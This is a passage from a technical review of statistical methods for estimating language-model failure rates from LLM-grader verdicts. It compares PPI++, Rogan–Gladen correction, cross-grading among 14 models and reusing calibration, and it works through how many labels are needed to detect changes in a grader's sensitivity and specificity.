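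On real data sets, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as 10% more labels would. Splitting the outputs by the grader's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, and helped most when there were few labels.

Fixing a rate at the wrong value causes a bias that doesn't go away as the data grow. Shen and colleagues show that here too, an error in the false-flag rate matters far more than one in sensitivity when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator fixes both rates at their old values and combines 700 random new labels with 9,300 verdicts. If specificity were really 0.97 instead of 0.98, and the true failure rate were 1%, the estimate would centre on 1.95%, because the verdicts outweigh the labels and are corrected with the wrong specificity. The old rates with no new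 labels would give 2.1%, and the new labels on their own would centre on 1%.

### Pooling many graders and models

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to assess new models without labelling any of their outputs. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students and then grade one another's feedback. Most graders caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback but passed more than 96% of the valid feedback.

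The 14 × 14 grid gives 196 flag rates. The regression fits 14 failure rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities to them through the flag-rate equation. A penalty, weighted most heavily towards sensitivity, keeps the estimates close to what people found on the models they had labelled. A new model adds one row to the grid, and the regression estimates its failure rate together with all the other values.

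With no labelled models, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled model, the maximum error was about the same as the best voting rule's 2.8 points. That rule flagged an item if at least four of the 14 graders did. With five labelled models, the maximum error was 1.2 points.

The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks. People had labelled six models, so each test that used five could predict only the sixth, and the average covers just six predictions. The six failure rates were also similar, with four between 6.5% and 7.2%. Guessing that each model failed as often as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points. Labelling five of the models also took people about 200 hours.

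The regression also assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Pooling 14 graders averages out their individual quirks, but it wouldn't help if a new model made mistakes that all of them missed.

### Reusable calibration or fresh labels?

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, despite its larger variance, because its calibration can be reused even if the failure rate changes after people have labelled the outputs.

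Even when all the labels come from the new model, Rogan–Gladen can be more accurate than PPI++ if the failure rate changes after labelling but the grader's error rates don't. Suppose people label 700 outputs in the first week, when 1% fail. A month later, users are asking harder questions and 3% fail, so the grader flags 4.64% of outputs. PPI++ with the first week's labels and its λ of 0.29 would estimate a failure rate of 1.5%, because it counts only 29% of the rise in the flag rate. Rogan–Gladen estimates calibrated on the same labels would centre on 3%.

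Fiedler accepts that argument but objects to assuming that the error rates hold for a different model. He writes that shared calibration "cannot be a default design choice" and asks evaluators to justify it by reporting J for each model and the difference in J, both with confidence intervals. Once they show that J is stable for a particular grader and set of models, they can share the calibration in later evaluations. Otherwise, he favours model-specific PPI++, which did best overall on his MMLU-Pro questions but overstated the difference between the models in biology.

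The two positions are compatible in principle, since Lee and colleagues state the invariance assumption and Fiedler proposes a way to check it. They differ over who does the extra work. The check needs labels from the new model, so, as Fiedler says, reusing the grader's old sensitivity and specificity saves less labeling.

He used between about 240 and 430 labelled answers per model in each subject, where at least 23% of answers failed. The check needs many more labels when failures are rare. In the running example, only about seven of 700 random labels from the new model would be failures, and the margin on the difference in J would be about ±0.23. A one-point change in specificity is enough to double the corrected rate or push it below zero, but it changes J by only 0.01, so the check would almost never detect it.

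Looking for the particular changes that would do harm takes fewer labels. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting each change, with at most about a 5% chance of a false alarm, assuming the old rates are known exactly.

| Change in the grader | Error in the corrected rate | Random labels needed | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.99 | −1.1 points | 1,000 | Review about 20 flags, from 1,000 graded outputs |
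| Specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 | +1.1 points | 1,400 | Review about 55 flags, from 1,400 graded outputs |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | −0.3 points | 1,300 | None: reviewing all flags and 1,050 passes costs as much |

Checking specificity on the new model takes little labelling. Nearly all unflagged outputs are acceptable, so an evaluator can estimate specificity by reviewing only the flagged outputs and counting the false flags. If the old specificity was estimated from 500 outputs labelled acceptable, its standard error is 0.63 points, and no number of new labels could reliably reveal a one-point change from it. But an evaluator who has reviewed the flags no longer needs the old specificity. The old sensitivity is harder to replace, because checking it means reading more than a thousand outputs that the grader passed to find a handful of failures.
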